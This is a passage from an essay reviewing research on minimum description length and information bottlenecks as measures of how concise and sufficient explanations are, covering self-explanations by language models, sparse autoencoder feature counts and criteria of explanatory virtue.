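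On ECQA, the new explanations were 44% shorter than the drafts. On a scale from 1 to 3, human raters scored them 2.59 for conciseness, up from 1.73, and 2.17 for sufficiency, up from 2.02. Human-written explanations scored 2.60 and 2.83, so the method matched people on conciseness but still left many answers poorly justified. A version trained without the bottleneck produced explanations about 40% longer, which suggests that the damaged examples weren't the only reason for the brevity. But β penalizes the information kept from the draft rather than the number of words, so a model could still express a compact idea in a long sentence.

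In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), one language model summarises a student's past answers within a fixed length, and another predicts the student's next answers from the summary alone. The predictions were usually within 2% of the accuracy with the full record, and the gap narrowed as the length limit rose. A strong summarising model with weaker predicting models did 5–10% better than the reverse, which suggests that choosing what to include in a summary is harder than predicting from it.

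Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, found something similar when language models explained their own answers. Much shorter explanations often preserved accuracy, but shortening them too far reduced it. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) applies the bottleneck to step-by-step reasoning and gives credit only for information about the answer that the question doesn't already supply. This corrects the earlier version, in which repeating the question could count as useful information.

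Whether a short explanation is sufficient also depends on which other inputs are considered. For example, "On ice, 60 km/h is too fast" is sufficient if every bend has a radius of 50 metres, but not if some have a radius of 300 metres, which a car can take at up to 62 km/h. *Sufficiency is Relative* proves this dependence in general and suggests having the language model itself generate other inputs that fit the explanation.

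### How finely to divide a network's features

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) use description length to decide how many features a sparse autoencoder should have. Researchers usually prefer autoencoders in which few features are active at once. This favours enormous dictionaries of very specific features, because each feature can describe more of the input by itself. Description length also includes the bits needed to identify the active features. If L out of D features are active and each activation takes B bits, the description needs at most about L × (B + log₂ D) bits.

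A published GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 of its 25,000 features active and 7 bits per activation needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending GPT-2's own 768 activations would take 5,376. A dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would need just one active feature. The paper says this would take 13,993 bits, but the formula gives about 2,006, with 1,999 to identify the entry and 7 for its activation. The paper appears to have multiplied these two numbers instead of adding them. The autoencoder still needs the fewest bits, but by a much smaller margin, and it reproduces only 93% of the variation in the activations. Correcting the rest would take more bits.

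An experiment with images of handwritten digits gives better evidence. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that reproduced the images equally well. The one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, which could appear in several digits. The features looked like small fragments in autoencoders with more features active at once, and like whole memorised digits in those with fewer. The researchers judged this by eye and didn't test whether other people found the strokes easier to understand.

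Description length also helps decide whether a special case is common enough to be worth labeling separately. Suppose "red" and "car" each apply to 10% of inputs, independently of each other. Adding a third feature for "red car" lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If 9% of all inputs are red cars instead, adding the feature lowers the description length to 0.60 bits.

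### Simplicity among other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, include simplicity in a wider set of *explanatory virtues*, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. They distinguish three kinds of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They consider simplicity one of the three most important virtues, along with fruitfulness (success on data that wasn't available when someone wrote the explanation) and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases

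log P(data | explanation) − complexity

If complexity is measured as length in bits, this value is the minimum description length (MDL) total with its sign reversed. A padded explanation fails the test because deleting the padding increases the value.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to compare four ways of explaining neural networks:

| Method | Measure of accuracy | Limit on complexity | Main weakness |
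| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering similar inputs or activations | How well the clusters predict the network's behaviour | Number of clusters | Doesn't identify causes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Reconstruction error | Number of active features, or bits in the MDL version | Extra features can be hard to justify |
| Circuits, the parts of a network that perform a task | Whether changing the parts has the expected effects | No unnecessary parts | Usually explains each task separately |
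| Compact proofs | A guaranteed minimum for the network's performance | Computation needed to check the proof | No known way to apply it to much larger models |

The researchers find compact proofs promising because the method accounts for many virtues. It turns an explanation into a program that proves the network will get at least a certain share of answers right. Running the network on every input would also prove this, but it would take a great deal of computation, much like listing every active input. A good explanation provides a nearly equal guarantee with less computation. The method has no rule for how much extra computation a better guarantee justifies, so it keeps the two quantities separate. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements on a three-level rubric, not experimental results.

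### Whose language and whose knowledge

The length of an explanation depends on the code used to write it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2^k explanations can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so short codes are scarce. If someone invents a word for exactly the 100 active inputs and gives it a one-bit code, the codes for the 1,024 ordinary labels must grow from 10 bits to 11. The invented word then scores best even if the inputs have nothing else in common. Franklin-Hall's objection to gerrymandered variables applies here too. Evaluators can limit the problem by fixing the language before they see the data.

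The choice of language matters less as the number of cases grows. Over a million inputs, a difference of 10 bits between labels is tiny compared with the number of bits needed to correct a poor label's errors. For a single crash, there may be almost nothing to correct, so the language largely determines which explanation has the shorter total description. I therefore trust description length more for explanations of regularities than for explanations of single events.

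An explanation's length also depends on what the reader already knows, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi define length relative to a background theory. If the reader isn't a chemist, an explanation that attributes the warehouse fire to "ethyl chloride" must also include the bits needed to say that ethyl chloride burns.

Even for one reader, the shortest message may be hard to understand. A compressed file is shorter than the original text, but nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require each feature to make sense by itself, because 25,000 features form over 300 million pairs. For ordinary prose, *Mediators* (2022) cites research suggesting that dense explanations can be less satisfying, understandable and useful. Comparing burnout to a phone that never gets a full charge takes more words than a definition but may help a reader more.

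A short explanation can also be false. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* points out that if the wrong answers in a dataset all follow one consistent rule, that rule may be as short as the true one. In that case, MDL would not favor the true rule.

Sometimes no short and accurate explanation exists. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) derives a trade-off between the complexity of a system's environment, the system's performance, and how faithful and interpretable an explanation of it can be. MDL allows a short explanation to be wrong about some cases, as long as the message includes the corrections. Evaluators should therefore report the length of the explanation and the length of the corrections separately. In *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025), for example, the total description of random noise was very long, but almost all of it was in the second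 part, which corrects errors and fills in missing detail. Likewise, 196 of the 206 bits in the broad label's message are corrections, which supply information missing from the label.
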